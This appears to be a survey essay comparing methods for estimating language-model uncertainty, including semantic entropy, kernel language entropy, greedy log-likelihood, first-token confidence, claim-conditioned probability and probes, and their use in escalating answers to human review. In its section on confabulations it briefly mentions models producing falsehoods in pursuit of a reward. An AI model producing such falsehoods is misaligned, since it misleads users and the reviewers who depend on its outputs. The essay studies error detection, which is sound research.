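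A question such as "What did she study?" fixes the type of claim, so the answers differ mainly in what the model says about it. This step relaxes the equivalence test by counting two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half the answers to a question are refusals, containing words such as "unknown" or "not available", the system gives that question the highest possible uncertainty.

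OATML tried this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The discrete version of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two baselines, one that asked GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true and one adapted from P(True). When more than the most uncertain 20% of claims were rejected, however, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with P(True) than with semantic entropy.

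The test has no token-level baseline because GPT-4's output probabilities were not available at the time. It is also small, and OATML says that badly targeted questions were the main source of errors. The procedure also takes a lot of computation. It generates eighteen new answers for each claim, or nearly 130 for an average biography in the set, not counting the steps that extract claims, write questions and compare answers.

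### A claim about arbitrary errors

OATML claims that semantic entropy detects "confabulations" rather than all false statements. It defines confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes an incorrect one, KRAS G12D, even though the instructions are identical.

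The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning, falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward, and errors that it repeats because its training data contained a misconception. These errors can have low semantic entropy because the model's answers agree in meaning.

The experiments nevertheless scored the method on all wrong answers, whatever their cause. OATML therefore treats its AUROC figures as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. It also infers that confabulations are a principal kind of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on correct and incorrect answers, which could in principle detect other kinds of error too. That inference is weaker, because the classifier may have been poor at detecting any kind of error. The study did not label errors by cause, which would have tested the inference directly.

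### Why training on tokens can calibrate meanings

Semantic entropy uses the share of answers in a cluster to measure the model's confidence in that meaning. These shares are often related to accuracy, even though pretraining scores a model on the next token rather than on clusters of answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation.

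Semantic confidence here is the probability of the model's most likely meaning, which is 0.8 in the Canberra example. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches how often the most likely meaning is correct.

The explanation starts from the loss that pretraining minimises, which is the average surprisal of the correct text. Suppose that on some group of questions a model has a semantic confidence of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. It could multiply the probability of every string in its favoured cluster by 6/7 and the probability of every other string by 4/3. The favoured cluster would fall to 60%, the rest would rise to 40%, and the relative probabilities of different wordings within each part would stay the same. The average loss would change by

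0.6 × log₂(0.7 / 0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(0.3 / 0.4) ≈ −0.03 bits per question

A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss with a simple adjustment whose size depends only on the model's confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss.

The argument then assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The model writes one token at a time, so to make Canberra answers less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of the first token, which may come well before the name of any city. It therefore needs to estimate, from the question alone, how likely its answer is to end up meaning Canberra. The paper proves that a small extra computation is enough to make this adjustment if such estimates are available throughout the answer.

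This leads to the prediction that base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further, should be semantically calibrated when they can predict the distribution of their own answers over meanings before they start to write. They only need to predict what they will say, which is easier than predicting the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues call the mechanism a conjecture. The link between calibration and loss is fully proved, but the other steps rest on proofs of weaker statements.

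To test the prediction, they ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems and the other two factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning.

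Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Results were similar for phrases and sentences, which supports the claim that calibration can hold over meanings regardless of wording.

A second experiment tested the mechanism more directly. The researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's distribution over final answers directly from the question. Across fifteen combinations of model and answer style, calibration was generally better where the add-on matched that distribution more closely. This correlation comes from a single dataset of school mathematics, but it is what the theory predicts.

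### Where the calibration breaks down

Most models in use are trained further after pretraining, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers instead of minimising surprisal. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after that. In the evaluations by Nakkiran and colleagues, many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

A comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model suggests that preference training worsens calibration. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation to favour the preferred answer in each pair. Unlike fine-tuning on example answers, preference optimisation does not minimise the same kind of loss as pretraining.

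Step-by-step reasoning can break calibration even in a base model. A model that works through a problem generally can't predict its final answer before it starts, so the mechanism behind calibration fails. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but often led the others only modestly. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

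Confidence can also become more or less reliable as the model reasons. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that, after reinforcement learning, confidence becomes informative only once the model has committed to a line of reasoning. After on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's feedback on the student's outputs, confidence is useful early on but can later be misleading.

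Semantic entropy can still be useful for escalation when a model is poorly calibrated. All the models in OATML's 2024 tests had undergone further training, and semantic entropy still ranked their answers with an AUROC of 0.79. Suppose further training raises every confidence of 60% to 85% and every confidence of 80% to 95%. The ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but a rule that escalates answers below 70% no longer catches the first group. A developer would have to choose a new threshold for the new model.

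Good calibration is not enough for escalation, because a model with the same confidence on every question can be perfectly calibrated and still not help reviewers choose which answers to check.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reinforcement learning method meant to improve calibration over meanings. The usual reward for correctness gives every wrong answer zero, so it doesn't discourage a model from repeating the same wrong answer. The method samples eight answers to each question and adds a second reward, which is larger for a correct answer when the other seven agree with it and larger for a wrong answer when they disagree. Reinforcement learning of this type already samples several answers per question, so the only extra computation is comparing them.

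The table shows averages over four question-answering datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model family | Measure | Before training | Correctness reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Llama | AUROC | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| Qwen | Calibration error | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
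| Qwen | AUROC | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.868 |
| Mistral | Calibration error | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |
| Mistral | AUROC | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

The correctness reward alone left calibration about the same or slightly worse, while adding the second reward improved it for all three models. Adding the second reward also lowered accuracy somewhat. On the dataset used for training, the Llama model answered 27.0% of questions correctly with both rewards and 30.8% with the correctness reward alone.

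Yu and colleagues compute confidence as e^(−semantic entropy), with entropy in nats, so their calibration errors are not directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues. This definition gives the Canberra example a confidence of 0.61 instead of 0.8, so a model could be calibrated on one definition and not on the other.

### Predicting semantic entropy from one pass

OATML estimates that semantic entropy, including the comparisons between answers, takes roughly ten times as much computation as simply answering the question. It says that five samples are usually plenty, and that the total computation is often similar to that of letting a model reason step by step.

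*Semantic Entropy Probes* presents a way to avoid most of this computation. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing text. To train one, the researchers sampled ten answers to each training question, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the hidden state at a single token. Training requires a set of questions but no correct answers. The trained probe needs only one ordinary answer and adds almost no computation, though it requires access to the model's internals.

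The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They also worked on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, which fits the idea that a model can predict the spread of its own answers. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data included no such passages.

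Some of the high figures may have a simpler explanation. One dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and therefore low semantic entropy. The researchers suspect that a probe could do well on it just by recognising that type of question.

The researchers compared how well these probes and probes trained directly on whether answers were correct could find wrong answers. The two kinds performed similarly on the datasets used for training. On new datasets, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher in AUROC, depending on the model. They still did worse than methods that sample ten answers.

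### Graded similarity

Semantic entropy treats any two answers as either the same or completely different. OATML asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave "1 October 1998" while others gave just "1998". The method put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely confabulation.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, replace the clusters with degrees of similarity. An entailment model compares every pair of answers in both directions. Each direction contributes a weight of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. From these weights the method builds a matrix K, which records how similar each answer is to every other, and scales it so that the entries on its diagonal sum to 1. The score is the von Neumann entropy of the matrix, a measure from quantum physics:

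kernel language entropy = −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of K. These are never negative and sum to 1, so the formula treats them like probabilities.

For two answers with similarity s, the matrix has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit when the answers have nothing in common (s = 0), the same as for two separate clusters, and falls to zero when they are equivalent (s = 1). If the similarity between "1 October 1998" and "1998" were 0.8, the eigenvalues would be 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy would be 0.47 bits. Nikitin and colleagues prove that their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case, in which the matrix only records which answers share a cluster.

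The method outperformed semantic entropy in most of the 60 tested combinations of twelve models and five datasets. With Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia questions and from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical ones. With Falcon 40B Instruct, however, semantic entropy was slightly ahead on questions from Google searches, at 0.78 against 0.76, a difference within the margin of error.

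The method needs ten sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, so the two use about the same amount of compute. It can't skip comparisons by checking only one member of each cluster, but the extra comparisons add little compute because the entailment model is much smaller than the main model. The number of steps in the matrix calculation grows with the cube of the number of answers, but for ten answers this is negligible compared with generating them.

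## The case that token probabilities work when read at the right tokens

Defenders of token scores can accept that averages over free text mix doubt with wording, and still argue that the problem is the averaging. Suppose a 40-token answer includes a year as a single token, and every other token has an entropy of 0.3 bits from harmless choices of phrasing. If the model is certain of the year, the mean token entropy is 0.29 bits. If the year has an entropy of 1.75 bits, as in the Sydney Harbour Bridge example, the mean rises to only 0.34 bits. Slightly more varied phrasing elsewhere would have the same effect. A score based only on the year would rise from 0 to 1.75 bits.

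On this view, a single generation already contains most of the useful information, so a system that samples ten more answers to compare their meanings is using compute to get information it could have read from the first. Fadeeva and colleagues found some early support for this in their work on biographies, where preliminary tests showed that the highest token entropy in a claim identified false claims noticeably better than the average entropy did.

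### The probability of the most likely answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose a score that needs one answer and no averaging. The model answers by greedy decoding, which means that it takes the most probable token at every step, and the score adds up the surprisals of those tokens:

G-NLL = −Σ log (probability of the most probable token at each step)

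The name stands for greedy negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the greedy answer's sequence probability. Earlier work had used it as a baseline, and Aichberger and colleagues add a reason to expect it to work.

Their argument uses scoring rules, which are penalties for a probabilistic prediction once the outcome is known. The average penalty that a model would expect on its own answers is a measure of its uncertainty. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the surprisal of the answer, so the average is the entropy over strings. The same rule applied to meaning clusters gives semantic entropy. The zero-one rule has no penalty if the outcome is the answer that the model considered most likely, and a penalty of 1 otherwise. The average is then

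1 − P(most likely answer)

Taking the negative logarithm of P instead leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged and gives the min-entropy, which is never larger than the entropy over strings. Both rules are legitimate, so theory alone does not favour the logarithmic one.

The zero-one rule has a practical advantage because min-entropy depends only on the most likely string, whereas estimating an entropy requires sampling from an enormous set of possible strings. Greedy decoding can miss the most likely string, because a probable first token can lead to improbable continuations. Aichberger and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a language with 20 tokens and four-token answers, small enough to compute the true values. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true min-entropy, while entropy estimates varied a lot even with several samples.

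Aichberger and colleagues then tested G-NLL on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using trivia, elementary mathematics and questions from Google searches. They compared it with scores that each used ten sampled answers. G-NLL was best in 13 of 18 settings, with an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for discrete semantic entropy, the best of the other scores, and 0.677 for the entropy over strings. Using a sampled answer instead of the greedy one made G-NLL worse. They also warn against dividing the score by length, as perplexity does.

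The lead was less consistent on full sentences. G-NLL won ten of the twelve settings with short phrases but only three of the six with sentences. When the same language model judged correctness, G-NLL's average AUROC fell from 0.72 on phrases to 0.62 on sentences. Something besides variety in wording must have made errors harder to detect in the longer answers, because discrete semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, also fell, from 0.71 to 0.61.

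Aichberger and colleagues concede that G-NLL "does not explicitly account for semantics". In the earlier Paris example, the most likely string has a probability of 0.5, so the zero-one uncertainty is 0.5, although the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.9 across its two wordings. Applying the zero-one rule to meanings would give an uncertainty of 0.1. They describe that version too, but it requires sampling several answers and so loses G-NLL's computational advantage. G-NLL also leaves out what they call epistemic uncertainty. Measuring it would require comparing the model with the other models that its training data could have produced.

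### The first token of a short answer

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, use a single position. When a model answers a factual question in a few words, its first token usually commits it to a particular person, place or thing. Their score, first-token confidence, is the token entropy at that position, rescaled so that 1 means certainty:

first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

The system skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", takes the K = 100 most probable tokens at the first position with content, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. An even split between "Canberra" and "Sydney" has an entropy of 1 bit. The maximum for 100 tokens is 6.64 bits, so the score is 1 − 1/6.64 = 0.85.

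The main comparison was with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that fall in the same meaning cluster as the greedy answer. Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of short factual questions. A larger Qwen model judged the answers. The last column gives the probability of a lead this large arising by chance, estimated by resampling the questions.

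| Questions | Model | First-token confidence (AUROC) | Semantic agreement (AUROC) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.082 |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | < 0.001 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.008 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.416 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.014 |

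First-token confidence averaged 0.820 and semantic agreement 0.793. The gain was statistically significant in three of the six combinations, and Mistral on PopQA accounts for about two fifths of the average gain. Gabriel and Wang therefore claim that their score matches semantic agreement, not that it is better everywhere. First-token confidence requires about one eleventh as much generation, because it needs one answer instead of eleven, and it needs no entailment model. Asking the models to state their confidence as a number averaged only 0.700, although it beat first-token confidence by 0.002 with Qwen on TriviaQA.

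Two further analyses tested whether the scores contain the same information. The correlation between the scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, with a mean of 0.67. Combining them in a logistic regression raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. Gabriel and Wang conclude that the first token already captures most of the information that sampling provides. That is reasonable, but the gain is nearly as large as first-token confidence's lead of 0.027, so the sampled answers did add some information. With Mistral on TriviaQA, the combination gained 0.045.

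Wrong answers also tend to be longer, so the score might simply have tracked length. On PopQA, controlling for correctness nearly eliminated the score's correlation with length. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for Llama and Mistral.

Short factual answers suit this method because they leave little room for paraphrase. A model asked to name a capital city in a word or two can't open with "It is" or "The capital is", so most of its probability at the first position goes to the names of different cities. In the entropy identity, H(string given meaning) is close to zero and H(string) is nearly all H(meaning). Another baseline in the same experiment, which counted sampled answers as agreeing only if they matched the greedy answer word for word after minor clean-up, supports this. Its average AUROC was 0.791, and grouping answers by meaning raised that by only 0.002.

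Entropy at the first token can also fail to reflect uncertainty that appears later. In OATML's sotorasib example, the correct and incorrect answers both begin with "KRAS", so the entropy at the first position could be zero even if the model were split evenly between them. The same problem arises when the possible answers are two people with the same first name. G-NLL would reflect the split, since it includes every token. Conversely, if the model answers in a sentence, the first token with content may be "The", and the entropy there is unrelated to the fact in question.

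Reasoning models raise another difficulty because they reach a conclusion before writing the final answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) finds that tokens in the final answer score 3% to 20% higher on its measure of token probability than tokens in the reasoning before it. A high probability on the first answer token may therefore show only that the model is likely to repeat the conclusion it has already reached.

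Gabriel and Wang tested only English questions that the models answered from memory. They did not compare their first-token score with sequence probability or P(True), so their results do not show that it works better than a score for the whole short answer. They do not expect the score to catch falsehoods to which a model assigns high probability. They recommend it as a first check that takes little compute, before retrieval or human review.

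### Removing wording from the distribution

In a biography or a product description, the answer doesn't appear at a fixed position, so Fadeeva and colleagues examine the candidates at every word. Their score, claim-conditioned probability, tries to exclude uncertainty about how to word a claim or which claim to make.

The system takes the ten most probable alternatives at a position, including the word that the model chose. It puts each alternative in place of the chosen word and asks an entailment model to compare the result with the original text up to that point. An alternative that entails the original counts as the same claim in other words. One that contradicts it counts as a different version of the same kind of claim. If the entailment model finds neither relation, the alternative belongs to a different kind of claim and drops out. The score is then

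claim-conditioned probability = P(alternatives that entail the chosen word) / P(alternatives that entail or contradict it)

where P is the total probability of each group. In the earlier example, a model that has written "She graduated in" gives "1951" a probability of 0.5, "sculpture" 0.25, "painting" 0.125 and "art" 0.125. Suppose it writes "painting". The year drops out. If the entailment model accepts "art" as the same claim, as the method intends, the top of the fraction is 0.25 and the bottom is 0.5. The result is 0.5, which is the model's confidence in painting as against sculpture. The raw probability of "painting" was only 0.125.

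The uncertainty of a whole claim is 1 minus the product of the scores of its words. Function words such as "the" automatically score 1, and this rule alone improved the AUROC by 0.03.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested the score on biographies of 100 famous people, using an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia to label the claims. These are the AUROC values for the English biographies:

| Score | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 13B | Jais 13B | GPT-3.5 |
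|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Highest token entropy in the claim | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Probability of the claim's words | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

OpenAI's interface returned only five alternatives per token at the time, which may explain the weak result for GPT-3.5. On 100 claims from Vicuna that people checked by hand, claim-conditioned probability scored 0.78, while the automatic fact-checker, which had access to Wikipedia, scored 0.72. Claim-conditioned probability also scored highest in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, but its lead was only 0.01 in Chinese (over P(True)) and for GPT-4's Arabic biographies.

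Dentan and colleagues object that the entailment model is slow and, since its training data is in English, less reliable in other languages. Their method, Kernel Token Contradiction, replaces it with word statistics from Wikipedia. At each position it works on the 24 most probable tokens:

1. The system compares every pair of candidates. For each token it has a list of the few tokens that most often appear directly before or after it on Wikipedia. The pair's compatibility is 1 minus the share of these neighbours that they have in common. "699" and "499" occur in the same surroundings, so they get a low compatibility and count as contradictory. If one token is the beginning of the other, the compatibility is 1, because the model can still add the missing part.
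2. It treats the compatibilities as connections in a network and computes a heat kernel, a matrix that describes how heat would spread along them. Compatible tokens blend together in this matrix, while contradictory ones stay separate.
3. It scales each entry by the square roots of the two tokens' probabilities, so that improbable candidates carry little weight, and rescales the matrix so that its diagonal sums to 1.
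4. It computes the von Neumann entropy of the result, as kernel language entropy does for whole answers.

A claim's score is by default the product of its tokens' scores. If all 24 candidates contradict one another, the token score equals ordinary token entropy, so an even split between two tokens gives 1 bit. If all are fully compatible, the same split gives about 0.07 bits at one of the recommended settings. An awkward consequence of the formulas is that heat can spread between two contradictory tokens through the other 22, even if the model would almost never choose those. For example, if two prices contradict each other but are both compatible with the other 22 candidates, an even split between them scores only about 0.12 bits.

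Whether two words share neighbours is a rough test of whether they contradict each other. Dentan and colleagues checked it on lists of word pairs written by a language model. Synonyms had an average compatibility of 0.86, and pairs of related but different things, such as France and Germany, averaged 0.57. Different months scored 0.24, which is suitably low, but different animals scored 0.83, almost as high as synonyms. A model unsure which species to name could therefore look as if it were choosing between wordings.

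The evaluation covered 16 models and four European languages, with 9,359 claims in human-annotated texts. A second set of 19,884 claims had automatic labels. The results include AUROC and average precision at recall up to 20%. The latter measures the share of flagged claims that are false when the threshold is strict enough to catch at most a fifth of the false claims, which matters to a reviewer with little time. The table gives the best configuration of each method for each measure.

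| Score | AUROC (human labels) | Precision (human labels) | AUROC (automatic labels) | Precision (automatic labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Token Contradiction | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Plain token entropy | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Dentan and colleagues emphasise the precision of 78% against 69%. But they chose their settings on the same human-labelled data, and the lead disappeared on the second set. They note that automatic labels are noisy and that a few wrong ones can distort this measure, so the result on the second set is also inconclusive.

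The gain in speed is clearer. Kernel Token Contradiction, running without a graphics processor, took 5.6% as long as generating the text. A version of claim-conditioned probability with similar accuracy took 46% as long with a graphics processor, or 8.2 times as long as Kernel Token Contradiction. Fadeeva and colleagues, who developed claim-conditioned probability, had measured an overhead of 3% to 8% on different hardware and texts, so the method's overhead evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

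### The least certain part of a response

Other methods look for low confidence anywhere in the response, without examining what the alternatives mean. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) averages the token probabilities within each word, averages the results for each pair of neighbouring words, and uses the lowest pair as the score. With Llama 2 7B on questions about a passage, this had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for semantic entropy. Mean token entropy, which averages over the whole response, had 0.31, where guessing would give 0.5. The method did not keep its advantage on all longer text. On a set of open-ended responses with human labels, it averaged 0.60 and mean token entropy averaged 0.63.

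A low-confidence pair of words may not contain a fact. In the bridge answer "It opened in 1932", the least certain pair is "It opened", with an average of 0.375, so the year doesn't affect the score. Qiao and colleagues also describe a response that gave invented instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs. The model wrote the instructions with high confidence. The least certain pair was "Based on", and the response ranked among the least suspicious 1%.

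The Calibrated Entropy Score, which Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) present in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, keeps the average but adds the extreme:

score = √(F(mean token entropy) × F(highest token entropy))

Here F(x) is the share of tokens in a set of reference responses whose entropy is at most x. If a response's mean entropy is higher than that of 64% of the reference tokens and its maximum is higher than that of all of them, the score is √0.64, or 0.8. Across 80 combinations of models and datasets, the score's performance did not differ significantly from that of the best methods that sample several answers, though the researchers built the reference from the same responses they scored. Its advantage over a plain average was often slight. For GPT-4o-mini, the mean AUROC over eight datasets was 0.678, against 0.674 for length-normalised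 entropy. Villani and colleagues add that the score weakens on responses of fewer than ten tokens, where first-token confidence is most useful.

Any score that takes the lowest value in a text tends to fall as the text gets longer, because there are more places for a low value to occur. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) examined a method that averages confidence over windows of 2,048 tokens of mathematical reasoning and keeps the lowest average. Mallappa tested it on a small model's 16 attempts at each of 500 problems and found that ranking attempts by length alone worked at least as well as ranking them by this score. After accounting for length, the score carried no information about whether the answer was right.

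### How much this concedes to the wording objection

These results show that token uncertainty works for short factual answers. Scores from a single answer matched or beat scores from ten or more answers, and grouping the samples by meaning was barely better than comparing their words. But the wording objection hardly applies to answers this short, so the results give no reason to trust the same scores on free text.

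Fadeeva and colleagues and Dentan and colleagues, whose methods are for longer text, accept the objection. Both groups add knowledge of meaning from outside the model's probabilities, Fadeeva's from an entailment model and Dentan's from Wikipedia. Unlike supporters of semantic entropy, they compare the alternatives to one word in one answer, which takes less computation than sampling and comparing whole answers. Neither group tests its method against semantic entropy, so it is unclear whether this shortcut performs worse on long text.

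Claim-conditioned probability could miss uncertainty that no single-word substitution reveals, because the entailment model is given only the text up to the word in question. If an alternative word seems unrelated at that point but would have led to a contradictory claim a few words later, the method discards it as a change of topic.

The same experiments suggest that wording corrupts token probabilities less than supporters of the objection say, at least when the score covers a single claim. Removing the effect of wording improved on the highest token entropy by 0.05 to 0.08 in the English biographies, but by only about 0.02 in the evaluation by Dentan and colleagues. Dentan and colleagues also tested the two parts of their method separately for how well they found false claims, using average precision over all levels of recall. Contradictions alone scored about 0.40, while plain probabilities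 alone scored about 0.45, close to the 0.48 or so that the two reached together.

In free text, a developer who wants to narrow the score to the right tokens first needs another model to find them. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 to split each biography into claims and then matched the words of each claim to the original tokens. For Vicuna, about 5% of claims did not match, and the experiment left them out. The reported overhead of 3% to 8% does not include finding the tokens.

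## The case that neither kind of uncertainty measures risk

Semantic entropy and the better token scores both find answers that a model could easily have given differently. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers behind semantic entropy, warned that this misses the worst cases. In *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, the University of Oxford's announcement of OATML's 2024 paper, he said that semantic entropy won't catch consistent mistakes and that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic".

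Escalation is meant to stop false or harmful outputs, and the risk of an output depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm it would do. Critics of uncertainty triggers point out that uncertainty scores contain no information about harm, which any rule that weighs the harm from a mistake against the effort of a review would need. They also argue that the scores are a poor guide to whether an output is wrong.

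### Ten ways to say Sydney

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Asked ten times, it gives the answer in ten different wordings, such as "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney". Each string makes up a tenth of the sample, so the entropy over strings is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. All ten answers have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is zero.

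| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over strings (bits) | Semantic entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney, in ten wordings | 3.3 | 0 |
| Canberra, in ten wordings | 3.3 | 0 |
| Sydney, always in the same words | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra, always in the same words | 0 | 0 |

A rule that escalates answers with more than 2 bits of string entropy catches the error in the first row, but only because the phrasing varies. It also escalates the correct answers in the second row and accepts the wrong ones in the third. A rule based on semantic entropy accepts all four. Ignoring wording removes the false alarm about Canberra, but it also removes the accidental detection of Sydney. Looking only at the token that names the city doesn't catch the error either, because the model gives "Sydney" nearly all the probability there.

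### Errors that a model repeats

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives nearly every time it is asked, even if the wording varies. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's greedy answer with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They counted an error as consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers entailed one another. This test is strict, since a model that gives the same wrong answer in 90% of samples would give it in all 15 only about 21% of the time.

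Tan and colleagues counted errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so consistent errors made up a growing share of the mistakes. They suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be responsible, but they did not test either explanation.

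They then measured how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC values across four models and two datasets. The researchers trained the probe, which reads the model's hidden states, on correct and incorrect answers from one dataset and tested it on the other.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
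| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of consistent errors, which the researchers selected for having a single meaning. Some correct answers vary in meaning, so the AUROC can fall below 0.5. The result for token probabilities is more informative, because an answer can have one meaning and still vary a lot in wording. Token probabilities remained slightly useful with Llama 3.1 8B (0.63 and 0.62) but were almost useless with Qwen2.5 14B (0.55 and 0.49).

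A good overall AUROC can hide this weakness. When every error is compared with the same set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose four fifths of a model's errors are inconsistent and the rest are consistent. If a score has an AUROC of 0.90 on the inconsistent errors and only 0.45 on the consistent ones, its overall AUROC is still 0.81.

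Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) make this criticism more broadly in *Position*. They argue that most uncertainty measures for language models are a kind of clustering: they can detect how tightly a model's answers group together, but not whether the group is correct. They recommend holding the false-positive rate very low, for example below 0.1%, and reporting what share of errors a method still catches.

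Chen and colleagues also found that which answers count as uncertain depends on the measure used. For each measure, they took the 10% of answers to a set of science questions with the highest uncertainty. Their figures imply that semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15% of their selections, when two random selections would share 10%.

Sampling more answers does not solve the problem. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the agreement among wrong answers with a simulation in which the model has fixed preferences among the answers to each question and draws every sample independently. The simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement in five open models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics. To the extent that the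 simulation is right, extra samples only measure the same preferences more precisely.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) looked at questions for which all of a model's sampled answers meant the same thing. In some datasets, nearly half of these answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so it can't rank them.

Ma and colleagues' alternative uses logits, the raw scores a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 0 give two tokens the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 12 and 10. The method averages the negative logits of the tokens in a meaning cluster, on the theory that a model produces higher logits on material it has learned well. Among answers with a single meaning, this average had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.67. The usual training loss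 depends only on probabilities, so it does not directly fix the overall level of the logits. A developer would therefore have to check that the level is informative for each model.

### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions, each with correct and incorrect answers. A model that has learned a misconception will often repeat it confidently. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, compared uncertainty scores on this set with probes trained on labelled answers. These are the AUROC values for two of the models:

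| Method | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.94 |

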